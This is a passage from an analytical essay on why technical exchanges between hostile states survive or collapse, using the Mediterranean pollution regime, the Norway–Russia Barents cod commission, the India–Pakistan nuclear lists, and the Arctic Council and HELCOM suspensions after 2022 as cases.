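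Leaving out the PLO had a drawback, because Gaza has about 40 kilometres of Mediterranean coast and its sewage enters the sea. The convention still has no Palestinian party among its 22. Excluding a group can help a regime avoid a dispute, but it leaves the regime with no agreed way to obtain that group's data.

UNEP also invited scientists as individuals, so an Egyptian oceanographer could sit in a working group with an Israeli one without either speaking for a government or implying that their governments recognised each other. If a scientist said something embarrassing, the government could disown it. But the scientists could not commit their governments to anything, so the arrangement was better suited to exchanging methods and results than to negotiating limits on pollution.

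Finally, UNEP pooled the data by region of the sea, so a report could describe the pollution in, say, the south-eastern Mediterranean without naming the country responsible. Governments that feared a scandal, or feared giving an enemy something to use against them, had less reason to withhold their figures.

Pooling data makes it safer to share but less useful. A regional average can show governments that they have a common problem, which was what the plan most needed in the 1970s. Governments cannot use it to check whether a neighbour is keeping a promise. An average for the whole Indus basin would have been useless to Pakistan's flood forecasters. Pooling therefore works for slow problems that several countries cause together, but very poorly for urgent warnings.

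### Whether scientists built the regime

Haas called the Mediterranean a "most expected case" for an explanation based on knowledge. The subject was technical, governments were uncertain about it, and they had little to lose by listening to experts. If scientists had failed to influence policy even there, the theory would have been seriously weakened, but their success is much weaker evidence that it holds elsewhere, particularly for subjects such as advanced AI that governments regard as a matter of national security.

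Borzoni (2024), in *The Mediterranean Protection Between Environment and Politics*, offers another explanation for the plan, tracing it to a long series of treaties on marine pollution. Governments had agreed restrictions on oil discharges in 1954 and tightened them over the next decade. After the tanker Torrey Canyon was wrecked in 1967, they negotiated conventions on intervention and liability, and then on dumping. In 1973 a treaty on pollution from ships designated the Mediterranean as one of several areas needing special protection. Two regional conventions followed in 1974, covering the north-east Atlantic and the Baltic, and both dealt with pollution from land. On this view, the Mediterranean plan was the next step in the series, and diplomats already had models to copy.

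This account explains the plan's timing and legal form rather well. It doesn't explain as well why Algeria changed its mind, since Boumediène's government also had access to the models. The two accounts are compatible if diplomats supplied the treaty and scientists persuaded reluctant governments to take it seriously.

Outside money is a more serious rival explanation. Poorer countries received equipment, training and funded projects if they took part, and they might have joined for those benefits whatever their scientists believed. People who worked on the plan seem to find this plausible. Frantzi asked 25 of them to sort statements by how far they agreed with each, then used statistics to group people with similar views. Only one of the four groups rejected the statement that countries need some political, technical or economic benefit before they will enter an agreement.

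Haas could reply that the money was part of his mechanism, because UNEP spent it on the laboratories and training that gave southern scientists the standing to advise ministers. He could add that free equipment does not explain why a government would go on to regulate its own factories, at a cost far above the equipment's value. This reply is good on the domestic laws but weaker on participation in MED POL, which cost governments little and brought them something they wanted.

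The best way to separate the two explanations would be to find countries that received equipment but whose scientists did not gain influence. If those countries also changed their laws, the money would look more important than the network. There are few cases to compare, because there were fewer than twenty coastal states at the time and several were rich enough not to need UNEP's help. Scientists probably helped build the regime, but nobody has shown that they could have done it without UNEP's money or the earlier treaties.

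### Whether scientists kept it going

By the early 2000s, scientists seemed to play a much smaller part in the regime. Frantzi and Lovett concluded from MED POL's data, its policy documents and 25 interviews that the theory of epistemic communities explains how the plan was formed but not how it was operating by then. They held the interviews in Athens, mostly with people from the secretariat, the World Health Organization and a Greek research centre, so they could have missed scientists who still had influence in Algiers or Haifa. However, the documents support the same conclusion.

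Between 1999 and 2004 only eleven countries signed agreements to monitor pollution for MED POL, although the convention requires monitoring. The programme's database for 1998 to 2004, which Frantzi reproduces, has no entries from Algeria, Morocco or Syria, three of the eleven. Only four countries supplied figures on waste entering the sea from towns and factories. If governments had relied on science to run the regime, they would presumably have insisted on better data.

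Political hostility does not explain these gaps very well. Italy and Spain, which had no enemies around the sea, signed no monitoring agreement and do not appear in the database. Israel appears for every year from 1999 to 2004, a period that includes most of the second Palestinian uprising. Its contribution fell from 322 samples to 30 in 2004, but it was the only source of data on pollution carried by air to the south-eastern Mediterranean. Turkey and Cyprus both sent results every year from 1998 to 2003, even though Turkey does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus.

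The figures from Israel, Turkey and Cyprus are some of the better evidence in this case that technical cooperation can survive hostility, but this cooperation required little contact. Each country sent its results to Athens rather than to its adversary, and no official in Ankara had to write to one in Nicosia. The raw data from this phase were not public, so a government could supply them without giving its critics material to use against it.

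These data do not show that scientists kept the regime going. Laboratories took the samples under agreements that their governments had signed and could have ended. To show that the network protected the regime from conflict, Haas or his successors would need a case such as a government that intended to withdraw because of a war but stayed because its scientists objected. The reversals in Algeria and Egypt concerned pollution policy, not whether to stay in the regime during a conflict.

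Some of the people running the plan attribute its survival more to diplomacy. Frantzi identified four viewpoints, and in one that is common among the plan's staff and partner organisations, bringing the countries together is enough of an achievement in itself. People who think this have a reason to keep the meetings going whatever happens to the science.

### The regime during the wars since 2023

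Israel and Lebanon both attended the parties' meeting in Portorož, Slovenia, in December 2023, two months after the Gaza war began and while Israel and Hezbollah were exchanging fire across the Lebanese border. Egypt, Libya, Tunisia and Türkiye also attended. UNEP/MAP's *Report of the Meeting* (2023) records that the parties adopted all fourteen decisions before them, including one to set up a regional climate centre in Türkiye. Governments' formal reservations concerned four species of ray and a framework for planning the use of the sea.

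The condition of the data was less encouraging. At the same meeting, the parties considered a new report on the quality of the Mediterranean. A representative speaking for a group of countries complained that a lack of monitoring data from the parties had hampered the report and forced the secretariat to use other sources. Frantzi and Lovett had found much the same problem in data from the 1970s onwards, so the war can hardly have caused it.

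Egypt hosted the next meeting two years later, in Cairo. Israel had reservations about the climate centre's budget and the way the parties had created it, but agreed to lift them, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *24th Meeting of the Contracting Parties to the Barcelona Convention (COP 24)* (2025). Türkiye, the centre's host, had suspended trade with Israel the year before. Outsiders can't tell whether Israel's objection was really about money, but Israel framed it that way, which made it easier to drop. Lebanon and Israel both spoke in the ministerial session, and Libya was absent.

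The Cairo meeting also marked the plan's fiftieth anniversary, for which UNEP had commissioned an assessment from IDDRI, a French research institute, and the Varda Group. *50 years of the Mediterranean Action Plan*, by Rochette (2025), who co-wrote the assessment, describes the regime as particularly resilient through wars, revolutions and changes of government. Rochette credits it with helping to create marine protected areas, improve pollution monitoring and reduce pollutants from land. But he says countries are far from carrying out their commitments systematically and seem reluctant to negotiate new protocols; the latest dates from 2008.

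UNEP commissioned the assessment and the plan's secretariat paid for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin coverage, so the praise calls for some caution. The criticisms are more persuasive because neither source had an obvious reason to exaggerate them. In Cairo, the chair of the compliance committee said few countries were submitting their national reports. The parties responded by letting countries that had fallen behind cover several two-year periods in one report.

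This leniency may partly explain why the regime has lasted. A government at war gains little by leaving the Barcelona Convention, because its enemy would hardly notice, and it loses almost nothing by staying in and sending nothing. The Indus treaty was undemanding too, but India's suspension hurt Pakistan, which needed the river data. No Mediterranean state depends on an enemy's mercury readings in that way, so withholding them would put little pressure on anyone.

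The secretariat had collected 98.45% of the parties' contributions due for 2025, so it is hard to argue that outside funding alone keeps the institution alive. The argument is stronger for the monitoring. Three projects with European Union funding drive the current monitoring programme in seven southern and eastern countries, including Israel and Lebanon, according to an Earth Negotiations Bulletin report on a side event run by the secretariat. If that funding ended during a war, it would be difficult to know whether the conflict or the loss of funding had stopped the data.

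### Newer networks in the eastern Mediterranean

Scientists in the region now also cooperate on climate change, outside MED POL. An expert network called MedECC assesses research on the whole basin, much as the UN's climate panel does for the world. An Israeli scientist co-wrote MedECC's *Summary for Policymakers* (2020) with colleagues from Morocco, Cyprus, Greece and other countries. MedECC reports that an Egyptian scientist represented it at the Cairo meeting, where the parties endorsed the summary of a later report on water, energy, food and ecosystems. As in the 1970s, experts produce a joint account of a shared region and governments then approve it. Approval is only modest evidence of the experts' influence, because it does not oblige any government to change its laws.

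The Eastern Mediterranean and Middle East Climate Change Initiative, led from Cyprus, aimed to go further. About 240 scientists from the region and from Europe worked on its climate projections and data, and the initiative then drew up an action plan for governments. Leaders from ten countries discussed climate change at a summit that Egypt and Cyprus chaired during the 2022 UN climate conference. The initiative's scientific director, Costas Papanicolas, describes it fairly frankly in a paper in the Council of the European Union's *Science diplomacy* (2026).

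Papanicolas attributes the newer initiative's progress to three choices. The organisers based the agenda on shared evidence instead of political negotiation. They let any group of countries go ahead with a project without waiting for the rest. And they began with joint science, leaving policy until the participants had some reason to trust each other. Haas's scientists also began with measurement, but the Barcelona Convention requires its parties to decide together. Under the newer initiative, two hostile states need never agree on the same project.

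The results so far are mixed. Papanicolas describes the initiative as "slowed, but not stopped". Some countries have taken part in name only, stable funding has been hard to find, and the organisers have had to win support again after each change of government. Haas expected scientists to become established inside ministries and keep policy moving from there, but the work still depends on a small number of relationships, and good science has been much easier to produce than decisions based on it. Because Papanicolas has an interest in the initiative's reputation, these admissions are more convincing than his claim that most comparable efforts would have stopped at the start.

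## Mutual dependence and the Barents Sea fishery

Mediterranean governments lose little when an enemy withholds its pollution data, but Norway and Russia would both lose valuable fish if they stopped managing the Barents Sea together. This mutual dependence is a promising candidate for premise 2, because an outsider can often work out before a crisis begins what each side would lose.

### When ending an exchange pays

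A government that is thinking of ending an exchange with an adversary can compare two quantities. L is what it would lose, such as fish or flood warnings. G is what it would gain politically, from approval at home, leverage in another dispute or simply the harm to its rival. For two states, A and B, the exchange lasts only if

$$L_A > G_A \quad \text{and} \quad L_B > G_B$$

Both halves of the condition must hold because either state can end the exchange alone. Even then, the exchange may not survive, since a government may misjudge what it would lose by stopping, or stop for some other reason.

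To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that in an ordinary crisis A's government would gain approval at home worth 1 point by ending the exchange, plus 0.3 points for every point B loses. In a severe crisis, the approval would be worth 9 points.

| Case | A's loss | B's loss | A's political gain | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fishery, ordinary crisis | 10 | 10 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Continue |
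| Shared fishery, severe crisis | 10 | 10 | 9 + 3 = 12 | Stop |
| River with A upstream, ordinary crisis | 1 | 10 | 1 + 3 = 4 | Stop |
| The same river, with B paying A 4 points for the data | 5 | 6 | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 | Continue |

Dependence is symmetric in the fishery, where both states would lose about the same if cooperation ended, and asymmetric on the river, where A would lose almost nothing. A's political motives during an ordinary crisis are the same in both places. B's need for the river data puts the exchange at greater risk, because 3 of A's 4 points come from hurting B. India was in roughly A's position when it suspended the Indus exchange in 2025.

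### Why the cod binds both countries

Brown explains that young Northeast Arctic cod feed and grow in Russian waters, then move into Norwegian waters to spawn. The largest fish are therefore on the Norwegian side. When Norway and the Soviet Union set up their joint fisheries commission in the mid-1970s, they agreed to divide the cod and haddock equally and to let each other's boats into their waters. Norway and Russia now set aside 14% of the cod for other countries (Nilsen, 2026, *Norway and Russia agree to increase cod and haddock quotas*).

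Jørgensen (2026), in *Det norsk-russiske fiskerisamarbeidet*, calls the result a "balance of terror". If the cooperation collapsed, Russia would expect to lose access to the Norwegian zone and its large cod. Norway would have reason to fear that Russian boats would catch more young fish before they could grow and swim west.

For 2026, Norway and Russia could each catch up to 200,000 tonnes of cod in the other's zone, within their national quotas, according to the Norwegian government's *Kvanta i 2026 for gjensidig fangst av torsk, hyse, blåkveite og uer*. Neither country's quota was that large, so Russian boats could in principle have caught all their cod in Norwegian waters. Brown cites an estimate that the fishery is worth nearly $3 billion a year. According to Jørgensen, the agreement with Russia provides about half the income Norway secures through its annual fishing agreements with neighbours.

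Norway and Russia depend on each other about equally in this fishery, but Russia would feel its loss sooner. Russian boats would lose the Norwegian grounds as soon as their licences ran out, whereas Norway would suffer over several years as fewer young cod reached its waters. Russia would also reduce its own future catches by fishing harder in its nursery grounds.

### What the scientists do

Norwegian and Soviet marine scientists began working together in the 1950s, according to *The Development of Scientific Cooperation under the Norway–Russia Fisheries Regime* (Hammer and Hoel, 2012). Most of the work now involves Norway's Institute of Marine Research and VNIRO, a Russian state institute with a branch in Murmansk.

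Their plan for 2026 included a winter survey from January to March and a wider ecosystem survey from August to October, with research ships from both countries covering both zones. The scientists trawl at fixed points, use sonar to estimate how many fish are in the water, and record the age and maturity of the fish they catch. They also examine stomach contents to help estimate how many fish die from causes other than fishing. They combine the results with data on each country's commercial catches in a model of the stock. Neither institute could estimate the stock nearly as well with data from only its own side of the boundary.

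The scientists then apply a rule that the commission adopted in 2016. Its target fishing rate, which measures how quickly fishing removes cod from the stock, is 0.40. If there are less than 460,000 tonnes of spawning fish, the scientists reduce the rate in proportion. For 2026 they expected about 325,500 tonnes, so the rate fell to 0.40 × 325,500 ÷ 460,000, or 0.283. At that rate they predicted catches of 214,765 tonnes in 2026, 270,953 in 2027 and 322,601 in 2028. The joint working group's *Advice on fishing opportunities for Northeast Arctic cod in 2026* (JRN-AFWG, 2025) recommended a quota equal to the average of the three, 269,440 tonnes.

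The rule gives the negotiators a quota figure that neither delegation chose that year. They may depart from it, but only openly, because the scientists publish the calculation. This gives the quota some protection from other disputes, since a government that wants to use it in one must first explain why the formula no longer applies.

### From the ICES suspension to Istanbul

Until 2022 the scientists worked through the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), an intergovernmental body that advises on fish stocks. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, Norway froze most official cooperation with Russia. It made exceptions for border control, search and rescue, and fisheries research and management in the Barents Sea, according to *On ice but not broken* (Misund, 2025).

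ICES, by contrast, suspended all Russian participation on 30 March 2022, including in its work on quotas. That spring Norwegian and Russian scientists set up their own working group, which took over the advice on cod and four other shared stocks and kept using the methods agreed in ICES. Russia left ICES in December 2025, according to Havforskningsinstituttet's *Joint Russian Norwegian Arctic Fisheries Working Group (JRN-AFWG) Report 2026* (2026).

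The scientists kept the advice going after losing the institution that had organised it. They already had the surveys, the model and the rule, and they knew each other. But they lost an outside referee that had been useful in earlier disputes. In the early 2000s, Norway suspected that Russian boats were catching far more than their quotas. ICES accepted Norway's figures, but Russia did not. For 2005, ICES included 166,000 tonnes of unreported cod in its catch estimate, about a third of the agreed quota. If a similar dispute arose now, no outside body would check the numbers for both sides.

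Cooperation faced a more direct test in July 2025, when Norway followed the European Union in blacklisting Norebo and Murman SeaFood, two large Russian fishing companies. The EU had acted in response to what it called Russian hybrid threats. Both companies deny that their trawlers gathered intelligence. Their ships lost access to Norwegian ports and would get no new licences for the Norwegian zone. According to Russian sources cited by Jørgensen, the two companies catch 40% to 50% of Russia's Barents Sea cod.

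Russia responded by making fisheries cooperation conditional on Norway changing course. In August, after an extra session of the commission, Ilya Shestakov, the head of Russia's fisheries agency, said publicly that if Norway did not reconsider within a month, Russia would close its zone to Norwegian boats and divide the quotas in open areas according to its own interests. The minutes, which the governments published only in December, are much milder. In them Russia reserved the right to take countermeasures and to suspend its participation in the commission's working bodies.

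Russia's fisheries agency had also begun to promote a higher cod quota. In July, about two weeks after Norway announced its sanctions, the agency publicised a figure of about 315,000 tonnes. The joint scientists had calculated that a different rule might recommend this quota, but said they were not suggesting it as a basis for management. A technical exercise can easily become a bargaining position in this way.

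Shestakov's deadline passed without Norway giving way or Russia closing its zone. On 18 December 2025 the two governments agreed a cod quota of 285,000 tonnes for 2026, the lowest since 1991, according to the Ministry of Industry, Commerce and Fisheries' *Norwegian-Russian Fisheries Agreement for 2026* (2025). The quota was closer to the joint advice than to the figure Russia had promoted. Russia said it would withdraw from working bodies but also approved a joint research programme.

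In October 2026 the commission met in Istanbul, its first in-person session since 2019. It set a cod quota of 325,000 tonnes for 2027, the first increase in six years. Norway's fisheries minister told Bye that the sanctions had again affected the negotiations, but the two countries reached an agreement with the sanctions still in force.

### Why Russia stayed

Norway's sanctions should have made a Russian withdrawal more likely. Two of Russia's biggest fishing companies had already lost access to the Norwegian zone, so Russia had less to lose by withdrawing. The sanctions also gave the Russian government a grievance to act on.

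But Norway did not sanction the rest of the Russian fleet. At the December session, its delegation pointed out that other Russian-flagged ships could fish and use ports as before, according to SeafoodSource's *Norway, Russia agree on Barents Sea quotas for 2026*. That access gave Russia a reason to keep cooperating. The day after the agreement, Shestakov told Russians that their fishers would be able to work in both zones in 2026, as quoted in Interfax's *Russia defends interests on fish catch in Norway's economic zone* (2025). He could not have announced this benefit if Norway had sanctioned the entire fleet. Jørgensen thinks cooperation could still collapse, especially if the European Union adopts new sanctions that hurt the fleet.

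The political gain from leaving was also smaller than Shestakov's threats suggested. Russian companies consistently asked for diplomacy, and some warned the government against copying Norway's sanctions. Officials also believed that the EU wanted a say in managing the Barents Sea and would profit from a Russian–Norwegian quarrel. After the agreement, Shestakov presented staying as a refusal to go where the EU had tried to push Russia. Leaving might therefore have looked to Russians like giving the EU what it wanted.

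This explanation relies heavily on public statements, and Russian officials had an obvious reason to describe a retreat as a victory. The retreat itself is easier to establish, because Russia demanded that Norway lift the sanctions and then signed even though Norway refused.

### What weakened

Norway's minister said after the December agreement that Russia was cutting back work on management and control, the exchange of statistics and research, according to High North News' *Russia Downscales Parts of Fisheries Cooperation*. But Jørgensen found early in 2026 that research seemed to be continuing as before, though Russia had suspended its part in the Analysis Group, which brings together information to detect overfishing. Jørgensen had the impression that Russia had taken the chance to leave work it considered unimportant or too revealing to Norway.

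Joint research helps both countries decide how much to catch, while the Analysis Group helps each find out whether the other is cheating. A state can depend on joint research and still prefer to avoid joint checks, so mutual dependence protects only the part of an exchange that both sides need.

By October the position had improved somewhat. Hønneland (2026), in *Norwegian–Russian Fisheries Cooperation Back on Its Feet*, reports that Russia seemed to be continuing with most of the working bodies after all. In Istanbul the commission set up groups on research and enforcement, but Russia refused to set up the usual one on statistics. The countries still exchange catch statistics, and Hønneland wonders whether Russia merely wanted some way to go on punishing Norway. If so, the refusal disrupted little, though Norway has lost a regular place to ask about figures that look wrong.

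The quotas for 2025, 2026 and 2027 have also exceeded the scientists' advice, though Hønneland counts only 2026 and 2027.

| Year | Scientists' advice (tonnes) | Agreed cod quota (tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 566,784 | 566,784 | None |
| 2024 | 453,427 | 453,427 | None |
| 2025 | 311,587 | 340,000 | 9% |
| 2026 | 269,440 | 285,000 | 6% |
| 2027 | 312,667 | 325,000 | 4% |

The shrinking stock, which makes each further cut more painful for fishers, explains this at least as well as political hostility does. The dates don't fit hostility very well. The governments followed the advice exactly in the first two quotas they agreed after the invasion. They then exceeded it in the autumn of 2024, before Norway's sanctions, and the excess has since become smaller. They had also exceeded it in calmer times. For 2000 they agreed 390,000 tonnes when the advice was 110,000.

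The excess still matters because the stock has little margin. In 2025 the scientists estimated that there were about 330,000 tonnes of spawning cod, the least since 2000. They warned that any quota above their advice for 2026 would increase the risk of the stock falling below its safe limit of 220,000 tonnes. A Norwegian scientist quoted by Skeie said catches in the next few years will depend largely on cod born in 2021. Both governments can receive the scientific advice intact and still not follow it fully.

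### Personal ties as a wasting asset

Hønneland, Jørgensen's colleague at the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Norway, offers another reason why the commission kept working. Its members had known each other for decades and were used to solving problems informally during the annual sessions. They could still draw on those relationships when the meetings moved online in 2020. Hønneland worried that they would retire and be replaced by people who had never met each other.

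On this view, personal ties lose value each year unless someone renews them. The loss can be faster than it looks because a tie ends when either person leaves. If, for illustration, a tenth of each delegation retired every year, 53% of the original members would remain on each side after six years, but only about 28% of the original pairs (0.53 × 0.53) would be intact.

The years of online meetings give this idea some support. Jørgensen reports that the committee on management and control, which prepares difficult technical questions for the commission, met only once between 2021 and early 2026, and that several matters made no progress. In the 1990s, the commission used this committee and similar bodies to work out new measures, such as grids that let small fish escape from trawls.

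However, the commission also made some of its hardest decisions online. It cut the cod quota by 20% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 25% in 2024. Old friendships may have helped, but the delegates also had a formula for roughly how large the cuts should be. Personal ties probably matter more for solving new problems than for renewing old arrangements. This is uncertain, because the war restricted contact and soured relations at the same time, and either could have slowed the work.

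A better test would be a dispute between delegates who had never met. Such a dispute is now a little less likely, because newer members spent a week with their counterparts in Istanbul. Hønneland thinks it would have been almost politically impossible for Norway to send an official delegation to Russia or host a Russian one. The commission avoided both by meeting in Turkey. But one week is a poor substitute for decades of regular contact, and the scientists still planned to hold their own annual meeting online in March 2026.

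### Whether dependence explains it

Norway and Russia are hostile neighbours, since each treats the other as a military threat. Norway sends arms to Ukraine, and Russia's ambassador in Oslo described the 2025 sanctions as part of a "hybrid war". But the two countries are not at war with each other. If Russian soldiers were killing Norwegians, a Norwegian government that went on sharing survey data might not last long, and the research ships might be unable to sail. Such a war would resemble the severe crisis in the invented fishery, where the political gain exceeds even a large loss. The Barents case is good evidence that cooperation can survive sanctions and a war against a third country, but not that it could survive direct fighting.

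There is also a risk of circularity, because dependence cannot explain Russia's decision to stay if that decision is the only evidence of it.

In this case, anyone could have concluded before the sanctions that both countries had a lot to lose, because much of the evidence was available before 2025. Fisheries scholars had long described where the young and large cod live, and Jørgensen had analysed the balance between the two countries in a 2022 chapter. The commission published how much each country could catch in the other's zone. Norway had called the fishery critically important when exempting it from the freeze in February 2022.

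They could not have worked out so easily what Russia would gain politically by leaving. Jørgensen says it was unclear for much of 2025 whether there would be an agreement, although the facts about the cod were well known. The break-off condition therefore helps identify fragile exchanges but can't reliably predict when one will break.

Because the political gain from stopping cooperation is not measured, a defender of the theory can easily make it fit the Indus case. India was always upstream and always had less to lose than Pakistan, yet it kept sending data for decades. The defender could say that the political gain from stopping must have been small until 2025, or that India feared losing something else, such as the World Bank's goodwill. Either may be true, but without evidence from the time, this is the same circular reasoning, applied to political gain instead of dependence.

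A fairer test would be a change in what one side stands to lose, without any new political quarrel. For example, if the large cod moved east into Russian waters, Russian boats would need the Norwegian zone less. If the theory is right, Russia would then become more willing to leave.

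## Why some exchanges are cut off and others continue

In May 2025, two weeks after India suspended the Indus treaty, India and Pakistan fought for four days. Yet on 1 January 2026 they exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th consecutive year, as Rediff's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations* (2026) reported. Routine sharing of river data had stopped by then and did not resume. General hostility cannot explain the difference, because both exchanges involved the same two governments during the same crisis. The reason must lie in the exchanges themselves or in what each government could gain by stopping them.

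### Linkage, protest and insulation

India's suspension of the Indus Waters Treaty was linkage because India's demand concerned terrorism, not water. If India had stopped sending river readings until Pakistan repaired a faulty gauge, it would have been bargaining over the exchange itself, and engineers could have settled the dispute.

A government can also stop an exchange in protest, without setting conditions for restarting it. Linkage can end in a deal if the other side is able to meet the demand. A protest usually lasts until the government decides that it has made its point or that the protest does it too much harm. Governments often combine the two, and outsiders have little besides official statements to tell them apart.

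Several arrangements can protect an exchange from disputes over other issues, though none can stop a government that is determined to leave. A narrow scope gives those disputes fewer ways to affect the exchange. A fixed timetable lets officials meet without a new political decision each time. A neutral host means neither government has to receive the other's delegation, as when Turkey hosted the Barents fisheries commission.

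An exchange can be insulated without being secret. The two foreign ministries announce the nuclear exchange in press releases every January and keep only the lists secret. The Picnic Table Talks on the Jordan were kept entirely secret. Secrecy may have protected those talks, but a government can also drop a secret exchange without explaining why.

An exchange can also be insulated from political conflict without the people or organisations involved being neutral. The Indus commissioners each represented their own government, yet they agreed on flood data in 2002 while their countries' armies were mobilised. ICES, the marine science council, was not a party to any dispute between Norway and Russia, but it suspended Russian participation while Norwegian and Russian scientists kept cooperating.

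### The nuclear lists

The agreement behind the lists began with a fear of air strikes. After Israeli aircraft bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in June 1981, Pakistan's leaders worried that India might bomb their uranium enrichment plant too. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) reports that in 1983 Pakistan's chief nuclear scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would answer such a strike by attacking nuclear facilities in Mumbai. In 1985 the leaders of both countries publicly promised not to attack each other's nuclear sites. Officials put the promise into a written agreement, which the foreign secretaries signed on 31 December 1988.

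The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement* (1988) reproduces the agreement, which has only three articles. The first forbids each country from damaging the other's nuclear installations or helping anyone else do so. It covers reactors, fuel plants, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and stores of radioactive material. The second requires each country to give the other the latitude and longitude of its installations every 1 January and whenever anything changes. The third deals with ratification. Neither government has to say what a site does, how much material it holds or whether the armed forces use it.

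India and Pakistan exchange their lists at the same time. Each country's foreign ministry, in Islamabad or New Delhi, gives its list to a diplomat from the other country, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). No nuclear specialist has to travel or meet a counterpart.

The handover has survived, but the quality of the information is harder to judge. Akhtar and Neog point out in *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) that the lists are secret and the agreement has no verification measures, so outsiders cannot tell whether either country leaves sites out. Mehmood concludes that both countries have complied, though he reports that each has at times doubted the other's commitment.

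#### Equal vulnerability

According to Akhtar and Neog, the agreement has lasted largely because both governments feel vulnerable. Each country has reactors that the other could attack, and an attack could spread radioactive material over a city. On the Indus, by contrast, Pakistan is much more vulnerable than India.

This explains very well why neither country bombs the other's reactors, but it is less convincing on why they exchange lists. If India withheld its list one January, the promise not to attack and Pakistan's ability to retaliate would both remain. Mehmood reports an objection from Toby Dalton, an American nuclear policy analyst, that satellite images have made the lists obsolete.

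Mehmood replies that the lists help the armed forces avoid attacking a nuclear site by accident. The military procedures are secret, but he presumes that both militaries enter the coordinates into their weapons systems as places not to strike. If so, both countries would lose something by stopping the exchange, especially when one of them had built a new site.

Neither government could do the other much harm by withholding the lists. Each country would probably lose little by breaking off the exchange (L), but it would also gain little (G). India's G was larger for the Indus data, which Pakistan needed.

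#### An automatic timetable

Because the date is fixed, neither government has to propose the exchange or appear to be asking for a favour, and a missed exchange would be conspicuous. India and Pakistan also exchange lists of prisoners every 1 January and 1 July, under a separate 2008 agreement. In January 2026 India listed 391 civilian prisoners and 33 fishermen, and Pakistan listed 58 civilian prisoners and 199 fishermen. These lists have nothing to do with nuclear vulnerability, so their survival is some evidence that a fixed timetable helps exchanges continue.

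The Indus treaty and the 1989 flood agreement also had timetables, but India still ended both exchanges. A timetable makes an exchange easier to continue but is not enough to protect it.

#### Very little content

A list of coordinates takes little work to produce and changes slowly. Both governments have also kept the agreement narrow. During the negotiations, Pakistan wanted a clause on regular contact between officials. India considered it redundant and worried that Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections, so Pakistan dropped it. Later, India repeatedly proposed extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan refused, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*.

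Akhtar and Neog consider this narrowness critical to the agreement's success and warn against widening it. They may be right, but exchanging so little information is also a small achievement. Like the Indus data, the exchange is evidence about coordination more than collaboration.

A single comparison cannot show which of these explanations is correct, because the nuclear lists differ from the river data in several ways. The most plausible explanation is that neither country could gain much by stopping the exchange of lists, and the least convincing is the timetable. The simultaneous handover may reduce the potential gain further, because India cannot withhold its own list and still expect to receive Pakistan's.

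### Russia's neighbours after the invasion of Ukraine

The eight Arctic states founded the Arctic Council in 1996, mainly to cooperate on the environment and sustainable development. Their founding declaration says the Council should not deal with military security, so they tried from the start to keep it separate from military disputes.

On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the other seven members of the Arctic Council paused their participation in all its meetings. In their *Joint Statement on Arctic Council Cooperation following Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2022), they accused Russia, which then held the chair, of flagrantly violating the principles of sovereignty and territorial integrity. They did not say what Russia would have to do before they returned. They said they needed to work out how the Council's work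 could continue, and in June they restarted the projects that did not involve Russia, according to High North News' *The Arctic Council*. The pause was more a protest than linkage, because the seven governments wanted to continue the work without Russia.

Cooperation with Russia in the Arctic Council has only partly recovered. IASC's *Arctic Council advances resumption of project level work* reports that in February 2024 the members agreed to let working groups meet online with Russian experts, while diplomatic meetings remained paused. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center says the ban on meeting in person has greatly hampered projects. In 2025 the Council approved its first new projects since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but political dialogue was still frozen in September 2026, according to Vedomosti's *МИД описал позицию стран НАТО по работе в Арктическом совете с Россией*.

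Russia also applied pressure by suspending its annual payments to the Arctic Council in February 2024 "until the resumption of real work" with all the members, as quoted in the Belfer Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation*. Its demand concerned the Council itself, so this was bargaining over the exchange rather than linkage.

The Council had done better in earlier periods of tension. Governments used it to negotiate three binding agreements, on search and rescue, marine oil pollution and scientific cooperation (Balton and Haig 2026, *Revitalizing the Arctic Council*). David Balton, a former American Arctic official, says the United States and Russia led all three while they "had problems with each other" (quoted in Ophaug 2026, *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?*). His description best fits the 2017 science agreement, which came three years after Russia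 annexed Crimea, and fits the 2011 search-and-rescue agreement less well, because the two governments were then trying to "reset" their relations. Still, the Council kept going after 2014 with much the same rules that failed to protect it in 2022, so the scale of the political shock evidently mattered more than the rules.

The Helsinki Commission (HELCOM), which coordinates protection of the Baltic Sea, had an even longer record of cooperation. Its founding convention dates from 1974, when the coastal states included members of both NATO and the Warsaw Pact. On 4 March 2022 its German chair, acting for the European Union and the eight EU countries in HELCOM, suspended all meetings involving Russia. The suspension was to last only until 1 April (HELCOM 2022).

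Two years later the same members extended the suspension "until further notice". In HELCOM's *Statement on the geopolitical situation* (2024), they demanded that Russia withdraw completely from Ukraine, but they did not expressly make withdrawal the condition for resuming meetings and promised only to review their position as the war developed. The suspension is therefore closer to linkage than the Arctic pause was, but still partly a protest. When the ministers met in Warsaw in November 2026, they said cooperation with Russia in the commission was still impossible, according to ELTA's *Baltijos jūros aplinkos apsaugos komisijos ministrų susitikime*.

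Russia remains a member, and the commission's then executive secretary, Strempel (2024), noted that its rules require unanimous decisions. The other members hold informal sessions without Russia instead. In April 2026, for example, experts on open-water habitats met online this way, according to Coalition Clean Baltic's *2nd Informal Consultation Session of the Expert Group on Pelagic Habitats* (2026). The work continues, but with less knowledge of the Russian part of the sea. A participant in a discussion reported by Aalto University said that Russia no longer provides data to the EU and that missing climate data make research harder.

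Norway's decisions help explain why these bodies stopped while the cod commission continued. In the same weeks, Norway joined the Arctic pause and exempted the Barents fishery from its freeze on cooperation. The Arctic Council's other members could carry on many projects without Russia, and the Baltic states could still sample their own waters, but Norway could not manage the cod alone. Stopping cooperation in protest is also easier when the effects are slow to appear. A missing year of pollution data may go unnoticed outside a laboratory, but fishers would notice a failure to agree quotas within months.

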